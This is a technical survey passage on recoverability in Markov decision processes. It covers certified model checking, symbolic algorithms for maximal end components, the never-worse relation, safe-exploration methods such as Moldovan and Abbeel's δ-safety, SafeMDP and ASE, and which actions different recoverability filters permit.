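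To show that V(s) < p, a vector x with B(x) ≤ x and x(s) < p is enough. Showing that V(s) ≥ p takes more, although the opposite inequality, x ≤ B(x), might seem sufficient. In the waiting example, x = 1 satisfies it, because waiting leads back to a state of value 1. The certificate therefore adds ranks. Every state outside H with x(s) > 0 must have a finite rank, and every state outside H with a finite rank must have an action that meets two conditions:

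- The average of x over its outcomes is at least x(s).
- At least one of its outcomes has a lower rank.

With x = 1, the first condition rules out trying, whose average is 0.5, and the second rules out waiting, so the checker rejects the false claim. With x = 0.5, trying meets both conditions, and the checker accepts.

To prove that such a certificate is valid, let the policy always choose an action that meets both conditions, and stop the process when it reaches H or a state of infinite rank. Every state of finite rank has a path to H, so by the block argument the process stops with probability one. The expected value of x never decreases before then. When the process stops, x is at most 1 in H and 0 in the states of infinite rank, so the process reaches H from s with probability at least x(s).

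In the tutorial example, the certificate for p = 0.749 assigns the value 0.75 to both states, rank 2 to the start and rank 1 to the choice state. The safe procedure has an average value of 0.3 + 0.6 · 0.75 = 0.75 and can lead directly to H. These values also satisfy B(x) ≤ x, so together with the ranks they prove that V is exactly 0.75.

For V(s) = 1, the certificate is the result of the double loop. Let x be 1 on the final candidate set C and 0 elsewhere. An action with average 1 then meets both conditions in the inner loop, because all its outcomes must lie in C and the ranks ensure that at least one of them is closer to H.

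Proving that V(s) < 1 without using probabilities requires another kind of rank, which is infinite in H. If s has a finite rank, each of its actions must either have an outcome of lower rank or have outcomes that all share one rank no higher than that of s. Suppose some states of finite rank had V = 1, and take one with the lowest rank among them. A policy that returns from it with probability one can only lead to states with V = 1, so no outcome has a lower rank, and all outcomes therefore have the same rank as the state. The same holds at every later step, so the system never reaches H, where the rank is infinite. This contradicts V = 1.

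Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm, another widely used model checker, and tested them on benchmark problems with a limit of 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory per run. They report 447 problems in total, though the two groups they describe, of 366 and 71, add up to 437. Exact policy iteration, carefully rounded interval iteration, or both solved and certified 396 of the problems. Each method solved many problems that the other could not. Interval iteration with ordinary rounding produced many invalid certificates, which the checker rejected.

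Policy iteration typically took at most twice as long when it also produced a certificate, and interval iteration took 1.5 to 4 times as long. Producing a certificate usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, but usually ran out of time for those with more than 10 million. The separate checker, which Chatterjee and colleagues proved correct in Isabelle/HOL, took a few seconds for models with up to about 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds for those with up to a million, with much of that time spent reading the files. Its results depend on the model it receives being correct, because the step in which Storm builds the MDP from a higher-level description is not yet verified.

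## Faster graph algorithms and measured performance, 2008 to 2026

The almost-sure test is a search of the transition graph, and interval iteration begins with a graph search to find the traps and the maximal end components (MECs). Models can have tens of millions of states, and the standard searches take time proportional to n · m in the worst case, where n is the number of states and m is the number of transitions. For a million states and ten million transitions, that is ten trillion steps.

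In *Symbolic algorithms for qualitative analysis of Markov decision processes with Büchi objectives*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2012) argue that the almost-sure test is useful even where a return probability below 1 would be acceptable. The right threshold p is hard to choose because models simplify the real system, but the almost-sure test needs neither p nor accurate probabilities.

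### From end components to almost-sure return

A faster MEC algorithm also speeds up the almost-sure test, which takes only linear time once the MECs are known (Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues, 2021, *Symbolic Time and Space Tradeoffs for Probabilistic Verification*).

The search that failed on the waiting example marks a state as dangerous if every action there can lead to a dangerous state. If we merge the MECs first, the waiting action disappears. The only action left is to try, which can lead to the trap, so the search now marks the state correctly.

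This works in every finite model. After merging, each unmarked state outside H has an action whose outcomes are all unmarked, and a policy that always picks such actions never enters a trap. The policy also reaches H with probability one, because a run that avoided H and the traps forever would settle in an end component, and merging leaves no end components outside them. Every policy that starts from a marked state has a positive chance of entering a trap.

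### Sets of states as diagrams

Symbolic methods work on whole sets of states and can store each set as a binary decision diagram, a compressed flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the model's variables. If a model has 30 yes-or-no variables and one of them records whether a door is open, the set of states with the door open has about half a billion members, but its diagram contains only one question.

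A symbolic algorithm can take unions, intersections and complements of sets of states, and it can compute all states that have a transition into a given set or all states reachable from it in one step. One pass of the backward search from H takes only a few of these operations, no matter how many states it adds.

Theorists measure a symbolic algorithm's running time by the number of operations and its memory use by the number of sets it stores at once. Both measures are rough, because the size of a diagram depends on the order of its questions and is hard to predict. One operation can therefore take far longer than another.

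### Searching less of the graph

The standard algorithms are slow in the worst case because they may search the whole graph in every round and delete only one state. Chatterjee, Henzinger and their co-authors have found several ways to avoid this.

Chatterjee and colleagues (2012) give an algorithm for finding the states from which some policy visits H infinitely often with probability one. (Reaching H once is the special case in which the system stays in H after arriving.) The algorithm repeatedly deletes states that have no path to H, together with the states from which every policy has a positive probability of reaching them. Each deletion may cut off more states from H. Any group cut off in this way must contain a state that has lost a transition since the last full search, because every remaining state had a path to H then.

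What the algorithm does next depends on how many states have lost a transition since then:

- If there are at most √m of them, it searches forward from all of them at the same pace. A search that meets H stops. As soon as one search runs out of new states without meeting H, the algorithm deletes everything that search has visited. No other search has done more work than this one, so the cost is at most √m times the number of transitions deleted. Over the whole run, this adds up to at most m√m.
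- If there are more than √m, it searches the whole graph backward from H. This takes time m but happens at most about √m times, because more than √m transitions must disappear before each such search.

The total is therefore proportional to m√m. An earlier algorithm had the same bound, but it stopped its forward searches after a fixed number of transitions, which a symbolic algorithm cannot count. The 2012 version avoids this count and takes at most n√m symbolic steps, making it the first symbolic algorithm for this problem to improve on n².

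Chatterjee and colleagues also give a "win-lose" algorithm. Earlier methods only removed states that fail the test, so they could not confirm that a state passes until the end. The win-lose algorithm finds both kinds of state as it runs, so it can stop early if the user wants to know about only one state.

For MEC decomposition, Chatterjee and Henzinger obtained bounds of m√m and n². The n² bound relies on the fact that if no transition leaves a set of k states, each state in the set has at most k different successors. The algorithm can therefore look for small sets first, ignoring states with many successors, and raise the limit only when it finds nothing. The m√m bound is lower for sparse models. With a million states, n² becomes lower only above 100 million transitions.

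A later randomised algorithm takes expected time almost proportional to m. It uses ideas from methods that update a graph's strongly connected components as transitions are deleted, instead of recomputing them from scratch each time.

These methods rely on data structures that have no symbolic version. The 2021 algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues instead uses separators, small sets of states whose removal breaks a component into much smaller ones. For example, if a component is a corridor of 1,000 rooms in which a robot can move both ways, removing a room near the middle leaves two components of about 500 rooms each. More generally, if some states in a component are far apart, the states at some suitable distance from a starting point form a separator. The algorithm removes the separator, then updates the MECs incrementally as it adds the separator's states back. If all states in a component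 are close together, the algorithm needs no separator, because a symbolic search takes few steps.

The table gives the bounds for MEC decomposition, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. (These papers treat each action's random step as a state of its own, so n also counts actions.)

| Method | Bound | With n = 1 million, m = 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | n · m steps | 10 trillion |
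| Small sets first | n² steps | 1 trillion |
| Searches at equal pace | m√m steps | 32 billion |
| Randomised, on average | m steps | 10 million |
| Standard algorithm, symbolic | n² set operations | 1 trillion |
| Searches at equal pace, symbolic | n√m set operations | 3.2 billion |
| Separators, symbolic | n√n set operations | 1 billion |

The separator method needs more memory than the standard symbolic algorithm. It stores about √n sets at once (1,000 in this example), while the standard algorithm stores a number that grows only logarithmically with n. Users can reduce the memory by storing fewer sets, but this raises the bound on operations, to roughly 32 billion with about 32 sets.

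### Several possible safe sets

Suppose a robot has several chargers and we want to know whether there is a particular one it can reach with probability one. It may be certain to reach a charger without being certain to reach any particular one. For example, if its only action leads to charger A or charger B with equal probability, we cannot say in advance which it will reach.

If nothing is random, the two questions have the same answer, and one graph search answers both. In MDPs, the question about a single charger seems harder. *Model and Objective Separation with Conditional Lower Bounds* (Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues, 2019; conference version 2016) gives an algorithm that takes time k · m for k possible targets, plus the time to find the MECs. This amounts to finding the MECs once and then running a linear-time search for each target.

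They also show that a much faster algorithm is unlikely to exist, using two unproven but widely believed assumptions:

- Multiplying two n × n tables of zeros and ones takes time close to n³ without the algebraic tricks of fast matrix multiplication. If so, no algorithm that avoids those tricks can answer the question in time k · n²⁻ᵉ for any fixed e > 0.
- No algorithm for finding an assignment that satisfies a logical formula is much faster than trying all assignments, once the clauses can be long enough. If so, no algorithm can answer the question in time m²⁻ᵉ when the number of targets is proportional to m.

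Both bounds concern many alternative targets and do not apply to a single safe set, which the randomised MEC algorithm already handles in almost linear expected time.

### Simple algorithms in practice

According to Bansal and Singh, a 2023 comparison by Felix Faber found that the standard algorithm, which they call BASIC, was the fastest symbolic method for finding MECs, even though newer algorithms had better worst-case bounds.

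A likely reason is that the worst case is rare. BASIC takes many rounds only if each round deletes very little, as in the chain of states E, E₂, E₃, … that made the double loop slow. Chatterjee, Joglekar and Shah showed in 2012 that the classical algorithm for a related problem, visiting H infinitely often, takes linear time on average over random models. Their result suggests that long chains of deletions are unusual, although real models are not random graphs.

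INTERLEAVE, the algorithm by Bansal and Singh, has the same worst-case bound as BASIC, n² operations, but it avoids some repeated work. BASIC finds all the strongly connected components before deleting the actions that can leave them. INTERLEAVE deletes many of these actions during the search for components:

1. Pick a state v, and find the set F of all states that the system can reach from v.
2. Find the set C of states in F that also have a path back to v. This is the component of v.
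3. If no action can lead out of C, report C as a MEC. Otherwise delete the actions that can, then any states left without actions, then any actions that can lead to those states, and so on. Apply the algorithm to what is left of C.
4. Apply the algorithm to the states of F outside C.
5. Delete every action that can lead from outside F into F, with the same knock-on deletions as in step 3, and apply the algorithm to the remaining states outside F.

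The deletions in step 5 are safe because no path leaves F, so an action that can enter F from outside cannot belong to any end component.

In the example of the household robot with the stairs and the pond, suppose INTERLEAVE starts its search at the pond. F and C then contain only the pond, which is a MEC. Coming in from the garden can end in the pond, so INTERLEAVE deletes "come in". This leaves the garden with no actions, so INTERLEAVE deletes it too, along with "go out", which leads there. If the search continues from the hall, it finds that the hall and the kitchen form a MEC, deletes "rush" and "descend", and is left with the bedroom and the landing. BASIC first finds the hall, the kitchen and the garden as one component, and has to search it again after deleting the garden.

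Bansal and Singh added INTERLEAVE to the model checker Storm and compared it with BASIC and with LOCKSTEP, a symbolic algorithm from 2018 with the better bound of n√m. They used 368 models from a standard benchmark collection and allowed four minutes for each.

| | BASIC | LOCKSTEP | INTERLEAVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound on operations | n² | n√m | n² |
| Models solved, out of 368 | 149 | 128 | 168 |
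| Mean speed-up of INTERLEAVE on shared models | 3.81 | 6.41 | – |

INTERLEAVE solved every model that BASIC or LOCKSTEP solved, and 19 more than BASIC. It generally used fewer symbolic operations and less memory. LOCKSTEP solved the fewest models despite having the best bound. None of the three solved the remaining 200 models within the limit.

Three models raise INTERLEAVE's mean speed-up over BASIC from about 2.7 to 3.81. They have the largest speed-ups, by factors of 93, 46 and 36. On the first, INTERLEAVE cut the time from 141 seconds to 1.5. INTERLEAVE was slower than BASIC on 24 models. On one model of a fault-tolerant computer system, it took 212 seconds and BASIC took 93.

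The calls in steps 3 to 5 are independent, so they could run in parallel, but Bansal and Singh leave this to future work. They prove their algorithm correct by hand and do not give a computer-checked proof of the program.

Computer-checked proofs exist for related methods, such as Kohlen and colleagues' version of interval iteration. *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (2024) verifies an algorithm for models described by variables, where listing all the states would take too long. The algorithm looks for good policies, not end components. The Isabelle/HOL proof covers the whole algorithm except the solver for linear programmes. A separate verified program checks each solution the solver returns.

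### Comparing return probabilities without numbers

For states with V between 0 and 1, the transition graph does not determine the value, but it sometimes shows which of two return probabilities is higher. In the machine example, state E leads to H or to the trap X, and E₂ leads to H or to E. If E₂ leads to H with probability q, then

V(E₂) = q + (1 − q) · V(E),

which is at least V(E) for every q. So if E is p-recoverable, E₂ is too, whatever the transition probabilities are.

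*The Complexity of Graph-Based Reductions for Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (Le Roux and Pérez, 2017) defines the never-worse relation. A state t is never worse than a state s if its return probability V(t) is at least V(s) for every choice of positive probabilities on the transition graph. If each state is never worse than the other, their return probabilities are always equal, and we can merge them. We can therefore merge all states in the same MEC, all traps, and all almost-surely recoverable states. We can also merge some other pairs, such as two states that share no end component but from which the system can reach the same two places with probability one.

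After merging equivalent states, we can delete any action that is never better than the alternatives. If one action in a state leads to E and another leads to E₂, the action that leads to E is unnecessary. Le Roux and Pérez point out that this also helps with learning, since a learner need not estimate probabilities that cannot affect V.

Le Roux and Pérez prove that if t is *not* always at least as good as s, some choice of probabilities brings V(s) arbitrarily close to 1 and V(t) arbitrarily close to 0. For any threshold p, s can therefore pass the test while t fails, so the transition graph gives us almost no information about how they compare. For example, actions b and c of the machine each lead to H or X, and either can be nearly certain to succeed while the other is nearly certain to fail.

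Deciding whether one state is never worse than another is coNP-complete, even in Markov chains. A "no" answer always has a short proof, but no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. The hardness proof uses a known problem about directed graphs, which is to decide whether some path from s₁ to t₁ shares no state with some path from s₂ to t₂. In the proof, t₁ is the safe set and t₂ is a trap. If two such paths exist, we can make the chain follow each of them with probability close to 1, so V(s₁) is close to 1 and V(s₂) is close to 0. If every path from s₁ to t₁ meets every path from s₂ to t₂, no choice of probabilities makes V(s₂) lower than V(s₁).

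Partial answers are easier to compute. One rule, checkable in polynomial time, is that t is never worse than s if every path from s to H passes through t. Le Roux and Pérez combine several such rules, each of which can use comparisons found by the others. Their method may miss some comparisons but never gives a wrong one. An earlier prototype that used some of these rules greatly reduced the size of some benchmark models.

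*Graph-Based Reductions for Parametric and Weighted MDPs* (2023) extends the relation to models whose probabilities are formulas with unknown parameters. Deciding exactly whether the relation holds is then coETR-complete, meaning it is as hard as deciding whether a statement about polynomials holds for all real numbers. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) extends MECs to Markov chains in which an opponent chooses the transition probabilities within given limits, and computes these components in polynomial time.

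## Safe exploration and the case against requiring certainty, 2012 to 2026

The algorithms described so far mostly assume that the model is known. A robot that learns by trial and error has to try actions to find out where they lead, and a single try may end in a trap. Safe exploration is the problem of learning without getting trapped.

### Why learning theory assumes a way back

Theorists often judge a learning algorithm by its regret, the reward it loses compared with a policy optimal from the start. They want the average loss per step to go to zero. Suppose a robot faces two doors and cannot come back through either. It earns a reward of 1 at every step forever behind one door and nothing behind the other. If each door is equally likely to be the good one, every algorithm loses half a unit per step on average.

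To exclude such cases, theorists assume that the MDP is communicating, which means that for any two states some policy leads from the first to the second with probability one. The whole model is then a single maximal end component (MEC), so no action is irreversible.

*On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (Dai, 2022) explains how this assumption enters the theory. The diameter of an MDP is the average time the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the worst pair of states. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer proved in 2010 that the regret of their algorithm UCRL2 grows at most in proportion to the diameter and roughly with the square root of the number of steps. A mistake then loses at most about as much reward as the agent could have earned in the time it takes to get back. But in the example of the robot and its cup, no policy retrieves the cup from the floor, so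 the diameter is infinite and the bound does not limit regret.

Moldovan and Abbeel (*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, 2012) object that theorists present ergodicity, the assumption that every state can be reached from every other, as a harmless technicality although it fails for most physical systems. A crashed helicopter cannot take off again, and a skier who enters a valley without a lift cannot get back up. Standard exploration methods add to the danger because they favour whatever the learner knows least about. One of them, R-max, assigns the highest possible reward to every action the robot has not tried often enough, so the robot heads for an unexplored cliff edge as readily as for an unexplored plain.

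### Return after a recall

Moldovan and Abbeel also reject the almost-sure test. They argue that in most environments there is always a very small chance that an unlucky sequence of events will break the system. If a helicopter has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing at each step of a flight, every action that takes it into the air has Q below 1, so the almost-sure test rules out taking off.

Their own condition uses a threshold δ and two policies. An outbound policy explores, starting from a home state. At a random time T an operator recalls the system, perhaps because fuel is running low, and a return policy tries to bring it home. The outbound policy is δ-safe if some return policy π satisfies

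E_M [ E_S [ Pr(reach home from S in model M, following π) ] ] ≥ δ.

The innermost term is the probability of getting home from S, the state the system is in when it is recalled. The next average is over the states S that the outbound policy might have reached by then. The outermost average is over the models M, weighted by their probability under the learner's belief. If the model is known, the outermost average disappears, and the innermost term for the best return policy is V(S) with H = {home}.

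The recall comes with probability 1 − γ at each step, so with γ = 0.999 it comes after about 1,000 steps on average. The helicopter would crash with probability 1 if it flew forever, but it is still intact at the recall with probability about 0.999.

Moldovan and Abbeel describe the condition informally as a guarantee of return whenever the recall comes, but the formula only constrains an average over recall times. With γ = 0.99, the recall comes within the first 161 steps with probability 0.80. A policy that stays near home for that long and then wrecks the system would be 0.8-safe. (The condition also works with a fixed recall time, which removes this loophole.)

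### One action, two policies

Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which forbidding the dangerous actions and permitting the rest does not work. In it, S is the home state and E is a trap.

| State | Action | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| S | a | B 0.8, E 0.2 |
| B | a | F |
| B | b | S |
| B | c | B 0.9, E 0.1 |
| F | b | B |

One policy takes action a in state S and then moves back and forth between B and F. It reaches B with probability 0.8, and from B or F the system can always get home, so the policy is safe at level 0.8.

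Another policy takes a in S and then keeps choosing c. After k uses of c, the system can still get home with probability 0.8 · 0.9ᵏ. This tends to zero, so the system ends up in E with probability one. With γ = 0.99, this policy's chance of return averaged over recall times is about 0.08, compared with 0.80 for the first policy.

Both policies take action a in S and visit B. Moldovan and Abbeel conclude that we can call a policy safe or unsafe, but not a state or an action.

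The example also shows a weakness of p-recoverability as a test of single actions. Q(S,a) = 0.8 and Q(B,c) = 0.9, so both actions pass with p = 0.8. If the system survives c, it returns to B, where V = 1, and c passes again. A system that checks each action separately can therefore destroy itself with probability one without failing the test. Raising p to 0.95 rules out c, but it also rules out a, and the system can then never leave home.

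### When the model is uncertain

Suppose a robot can go from S to B, but the way back is equally likely to lead through U or through L, and the wrong choice leaves it stuck. A way back exists in either case, but the robot does not know which one to take, so the definition of δ-safety requires a single return policy for all the models. Here the best such policy succeeds with probability 0.5.

Averaging the possible models into one is also a mistake. Suppose the robot's only way home is up a step of unknown height. With probability 0.8 the step is low enough that every attempt succeeds, and otherwise every attempt fails, so the probability of return is 0.8. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 independently of earlier attempts, so a robot that keeps trying gets home with probability one.

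When the model is known, linear programming finds the best return policy in polynomial time. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the problem is NP-hard when there is a belief over many models, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves it unless P = NP. Their proof starts from a logical formula whose clauses each require at least one of three statements to be true. To get home, the robot must pass through one of three states for each clause, and it can leave a state only if the matching statement is true. The belief assigns equal probability to every combination of truth values, so the robot has a positive probability of getting home exactly when some combination makes the formula true.

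With k variables there are 2ᵏ possible models, each simple. The proof shows only that it is hard to check a given outbound policy when δ is very small. Finding some safe policy is trivial in this construction, because the robot can stay at home.

Moldovan and Abbeel avoid the difficulty by using a lower bound on the probability of return. They do plan with the averaged model, but subtract a penalty for every action whose outcomes are uncertain. If P is the unknown true probability of an outcome and p is its average under the learner's belief, they add the following correction, which is never positive:

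σ(s,a) = Σ E[ min(0, P(s′ | s,a) − p(s′ | s,a)) ], with the sum over all next states s′.

Averaging causes an error when the probability of an outcome is correlated with the chance of getting home afterwards. That chance is between 0 and 1, so the averaged model can overestimate by at most −σ at each step. If the learner knows an action's probabilities, σ is 0 for that action.

In the example with the step, the attempt either moves the robot up or leaves it where it is. Each outcome contributes −0.16, so σ = −0.32. The lower bound v satisfies

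v = −0.32 + 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · v,

which gives v = 0.6. The averaged model gives 1, and the true value is 0.8. A penalty of 0.16 would have given exactly 0.8, which agrees with Moldovan and Abbeel's remark that in practice their correction was twice as large as necessary.

The algorithm first finds the return policy with the highest lower bound. It then looks for the outbound policy that explores the most while keeping the overall bound at or above δ. Linear programming solves both problems. After each step, the algorithm updates its beliefs and plans again, with the current state as the new home.

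The guarantee does not extend to the original starting point, because home moves with the robot. If each of 50 steps had an independent 2 percent chance of cutting off the way back, the probability that the whole route remained reversible would be only about 0.36.

### Grid worlds and Mars

In the first experiment, a robot explores a grid of squares with heights from 1 to 5. It can go down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the neighbouring squares. In one case, the robot can return for four of the five possible heights of an unseen square, and the true probability of return is 0.8. The robot does not go with δ = 1. It goes only for δ up to 0.6, the value of the lower bound in the example above.

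On random grids, the safe explorer uncovered a larger share of the squares than R-max did, because an explorer that ignores safety gets stuck early.

The second experiment simulates a rover on a 2 by 1 kilometre map of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The rover can descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it can easily enter a crater that it cannot leave. Moldovan and Abbeel ran it for 15,000 steps at several safety levels and measured how much uncertainty about the height map, expressed as entropy, fell.

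| Safety level δ | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. Even at δ = 0.98, the safe rover learned more than twice as much as the unconstrained one, but exploration was impossible at δ = 1. When Moldovan and Abbeel applied the same constraint to the averaged model without the penalty, the rover did as badly as with no constraint.

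These results support using a threshold when the terrain is uncertain, but they do not test the argument about unlucky accidents. In both experiments, a given move either always succeeds or always fails, so once the terrain is known, V is 0 or 1 everywhere. The best result also came at a risky setting, δ = 0.70, which allows a 30 percent chance that the rover cannot return.

### SafeMDP and deterministic moves

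*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) assumes that moves are deterministic. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, is given the result of each move but has to learn which states are safe, for example which slopes are too steep. It estimates a range of safety values for states the robot has not visited, using a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which nearby states tend to have similar values.

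SafeMDP adds a state to the set it may visit if the state meets three conditions:

- Even a pessimistic estimate puts the state above the safety threshold.
- The robot can reach the state in one step from the set.
- The robot can get back from the state to the set through states that meet the first condition.

SafeMDP checks the last condition by searching backward for states from which return is possible. This is enough because the three notions of recoverability coincide when moves are deterministic. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot never visits an unsafe state and explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. δ is the probability that the estimates of the terrain are wrong. If the estimates are right, the robot can return with certainty.

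They also tested SafeMDP on Mars terrain, an area of 120 by 70 metres with a crater in one corner. It explored over 80 percent of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations. A version that ignored the way back soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. Another version checked only whether a way back existed and ignored slopes. It treated every place as reachable, crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move. (For these tests, Turchetta and colleagues used less cautious settings than their theorem requires, so the proof does not cover them.)

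Wachi and Sui (2020) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that the safest policy is often to stay put. Their method keeps SafeMDP's deterministic transitions and its requirement that the agent be able to return. It first maps the safe region and then maximises reward inside it.

### Relying on a backup controller

SafeMDP searches for a return path as it explores. In other methods, such as Goodall and Belardinelli's, a state counts as recoverable if a trusted backup controller can return the system to safety in time.

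In a finite model with known probabilities, such a test is easy to compute. Let w₀(s) be 1 if s is in the target region and 0 otherwise. Outside the region, let

wₖ₊₁(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, c(s)) · wₖ(s′),

where c(s) is the action the controller chooses in s. Inside the region, wₖ is always 1. Then w_N(s) is the probability that the controller succeeds from s within N steps. The calculation ends after N rounds, so there is no need to merge end components or decide when the values have converged.

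Such a test can reject a p-recoverable state, sometimes for good reason. In the slow repair state D of the machine example, w₁₀₀₀ is only about 0.001 although V = 1, and an operator with a deadline would want D to fail. Other rejections result from the choice of controller. A controller that always sweeps the cup inward returns it from the edge with probability at most 0.95, so the edge fails at p = 0.99, although a controller that grips the cup returns it within three steps with probability 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992.

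### The case for probability one

Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020) argue for a stricter standard in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*. They warn that a learner that is safe only with high probability at each step will eventually take a dangerous action. If the risk is one in a million per step, an accident has about a 0.1 percent chance over 1,000 steps but is almost certain over 10 million. They consider a high-probability guarantee at each step too weak for health care and self-driving cars.

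The ASE algorithm takes an action only after establishing that some policy can then return to an initial safe set with probability one, without taking a dangerous action on the way. Actions have random outcomes, and ASE is not given their probabilities in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, it never takes a dangerous action, even in an infinitely long run.

This guarantee needs strong assumptions. ASE can establish that return has probability one only if it has identified every possible outcome of the actions on the way back. Trials alone cannot rule out unseen outcomes, so Roderick and colleagues assume a known lower bound τ on the probability of every possible outcome. If τ = 0.01, the chance of missing a given outcome in 1,000 trials is at most about 0.00004.

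ASE also cannot try an action before establishing that the action is safe, so it has to learn about the action from a similar one. Roderick and colleagues assume that the learner has a measure of how similar any two actions are, and that the safe set always contains a close enough match.

They also assume the learner can move around the safe set in a reasonable time. They say this fails only in unusual cases, such as a walk along a line that is equally likely to go forward or back, which they claim takes exponentially long to cover n steps. It actually takes time proportional to n², and becomes exponential when the walk is more likely to go back than forward.

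None of this solves the problem in Moldovan and Abbeel's helicopter example. If every flight might end in a crash, no flight can meet a standard that requires recovery with probability one, however much the learner knows. That standard is usable only if the model contains ways back with no risk of an accident.

### Recovering reward instead of position

Moldovan and Abbeel require the system to be able to return to a state. Dai points out that some irreversible changes, such as mixing cream into coffee, are harmless or even desirable, and argues that the system should instead be able to recover its reward. Dai calls an MDP recoverable if every state has the same optimal gain, which is the highest long-run average reward per step that any policy achieves from that state.

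Suppose the household robot that cannot climb stairs earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends in the kitchen. Its only action there leads to the hall, so it can be in the kitchen at most every second step, and the optimal gain downstairs is 0.5. The gain upstairs is also 0.5, because the robot can drive down. "Descend" is therefore irreversible but does not lower the optimal gain. The garden has a gain of 0.95 · 0.5 = 0.475 and the pond a gain of 0, so the model is not recoverable. Without the garden and the pond, it would be recoverable, even though the robot could still never go back upstairs.

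Dai's definition avoids forbidding harmless actions, but it depends on a correct reward. If the robot breaks a vase on its way to the kitchen, its gain is still 0.5. A test of whether the robot can return to its earlier state would detect the damage if the model records whether the vase is intact. Such a test also works before anyone has specified a reward.

Long-run averages also ignore delay. A repair that takes two years leaves the gain unchanged, just as it leaves V unchanged.

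If the system stays in H after reaching it, and earns a reward of 1 per step there and 0 elsewhere, the optimal gain of a state equals its return probability V. Return to a safe set is then a special case of recovering reward, and the two views disagree about which reward to use.

Dai also thinks that earlier methods require too much prior knowledge and make learners too cautious. During development, people routinely replace worn parts or clear a robot's workspace. Dai models such help as a reset action that leads back to an initial state and earns no reward. If the learner can reach every other state from the initial state, resets make the model communicating, so standard learning algorithms work again. The aim is then to use few resets. In a small simulation, a version of UCRL2 that was given the effect of a reset in advance earned more reward and reset less often than two versions that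 were not. Dai accepts that the earlier methods are better suited to errors that nobody can repair.

### What methods from 2026 assume

Recent methods still differ on how certain return must be. Moldovan and Abbeel had rejected the almost-sure standard as too restrictive for most environments, but Shinde and colleagues keep it. Their rover can meet it only if the model leaves out unlikely accidents, such as a wheel breaking on ground that counts as safe. Goodall and Belardinelli use a threshold, and Guan and Li do not have to choose a standard because their model is deterministic. None of the three methods requires every state to be reachable from every other.

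## Which actions each notion permits, 2002 to 2026

Each recoverability test can serve as a filter that permits the actions that pass the test and blocks the others in every state. The system then chooses among the permitted actions on other grounds, such as reward.

Q is calculated as if the best policy takes over after the action, so a system that picks permitted actions on other grounds may do worse. It therefore matters, for each filter, whether permitted actions lead only to states that pass the same test and whether every policy built from permitted actions returns to H.

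| Filter | Permitted actions lead only to passing states | Every policy of permitted actions returns | Random choice among permitted actions returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost-sure | yes | no | with probability 1 |
| Threshold p | no | no | with a probability that can be far below p |
| Positive | no | no | with some probability above 0 |

### The almost-sure filter

If Q(s,a) = 1, every outcome of action a has V = 1, because Q is the average of V over the outcomes. So a system that starts in an almost-surely recoverable state and takes only permitted actions stays in such states and never enters a trap.

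But the policy may never return, since the robot could do nothing about the cup forever. To be sure of returning, the policy must also keep trying every permitted action, for example by choosing at random.

To prove that random choice works, let C be the set of states with V = 1, and let k be the largest number of actions in any state. By the double loop, every state in C outside H has an action whose outcomes all lie in C and include at least one closer to H. This action has Q = 1, so the filter permits it, and a policy that picks uniformly among the permitted actions picks it with probability at least 1/k. That policy is memoryless, so it turns the model into a finite Markov chain. The chain never leaves C, and every state in it has a path to H, so by the block argument it reaches H with probability one.

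Choosing actions at random can take much longer than following the best policy. Suppose a corridor has ten rooms before H, and in each room the robot can go forward or return to the first room. Starting from the first room, the robot reaches H in 10 steps if it always goes forward, but takes 2,046 steps on average if it chooses by coin toss.

Any rule for choosing among the permitted actions works, including a non-uniform or deterministic one, as long as the policy uses every permitted action infinitely often in each state that it visits infinitely often. If such a policy never reached H, it would end up in an end component with probability one. The state closest to H in that component has a permitted action that can lead to a state closer to H. The policy uses this action infinitely often, so the component also contains that closer state, which is a contradiction.

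Learning systems usually explore less over time, which can violate the condition. Suppose gripping the cup always works, but the robot grips at step i only with probability 1/2ⁱ and otherwise does nothing. The probability that it never grips is ½ · ¾ · ⅞ · …, or about 0.29. If it grips with probability 1/(i + 1) instead, the product is ½ · ⅔ · ¾ · …, which tends to zero, so the robot returns with probability one.

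The almost-sure filter never blocks a policy that returns with probability one, because any policy with a positive chance of taking an action with Q below 1 before it reaches H has an overall return probability below 1. The filter's only fault is that it also permits policies that never return. No filter can avoid this without blocking some policies that return with probability one. For every n, the policy "do nothing n times, then grip" returns. A filter that permits all these policies must permit doing nothing after any number of idle steps, so it also permits doing nothing forever.

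Julien Bernet, David Janin and Igor Walukiewicz studied the same difficulty in 2002 for parity games, two-player games whose winner depends on which states occur infinitely often. They found that a game may have no winning strategy that allows everything any winning strategy could do, but there is always one that allows everything the memoryless winning strategies could do. They called such a strategy permissive. In the cup example, the only memoryless policy that returns without randomising is to grip every time. A permissive strategy must allow gripping every time, and it may also allow some fixed number of idle steps first.

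### Risks that add up

The positive filter fails both tests after a single action. It permits action c of the broken machine, which leads to H with probability 0.01 and otherwise to a trap. A system that chooses randomly among permitted actions has some chance of returning to H, because the filter permits every action on a path to H, but that chance can be arbitrarily small.

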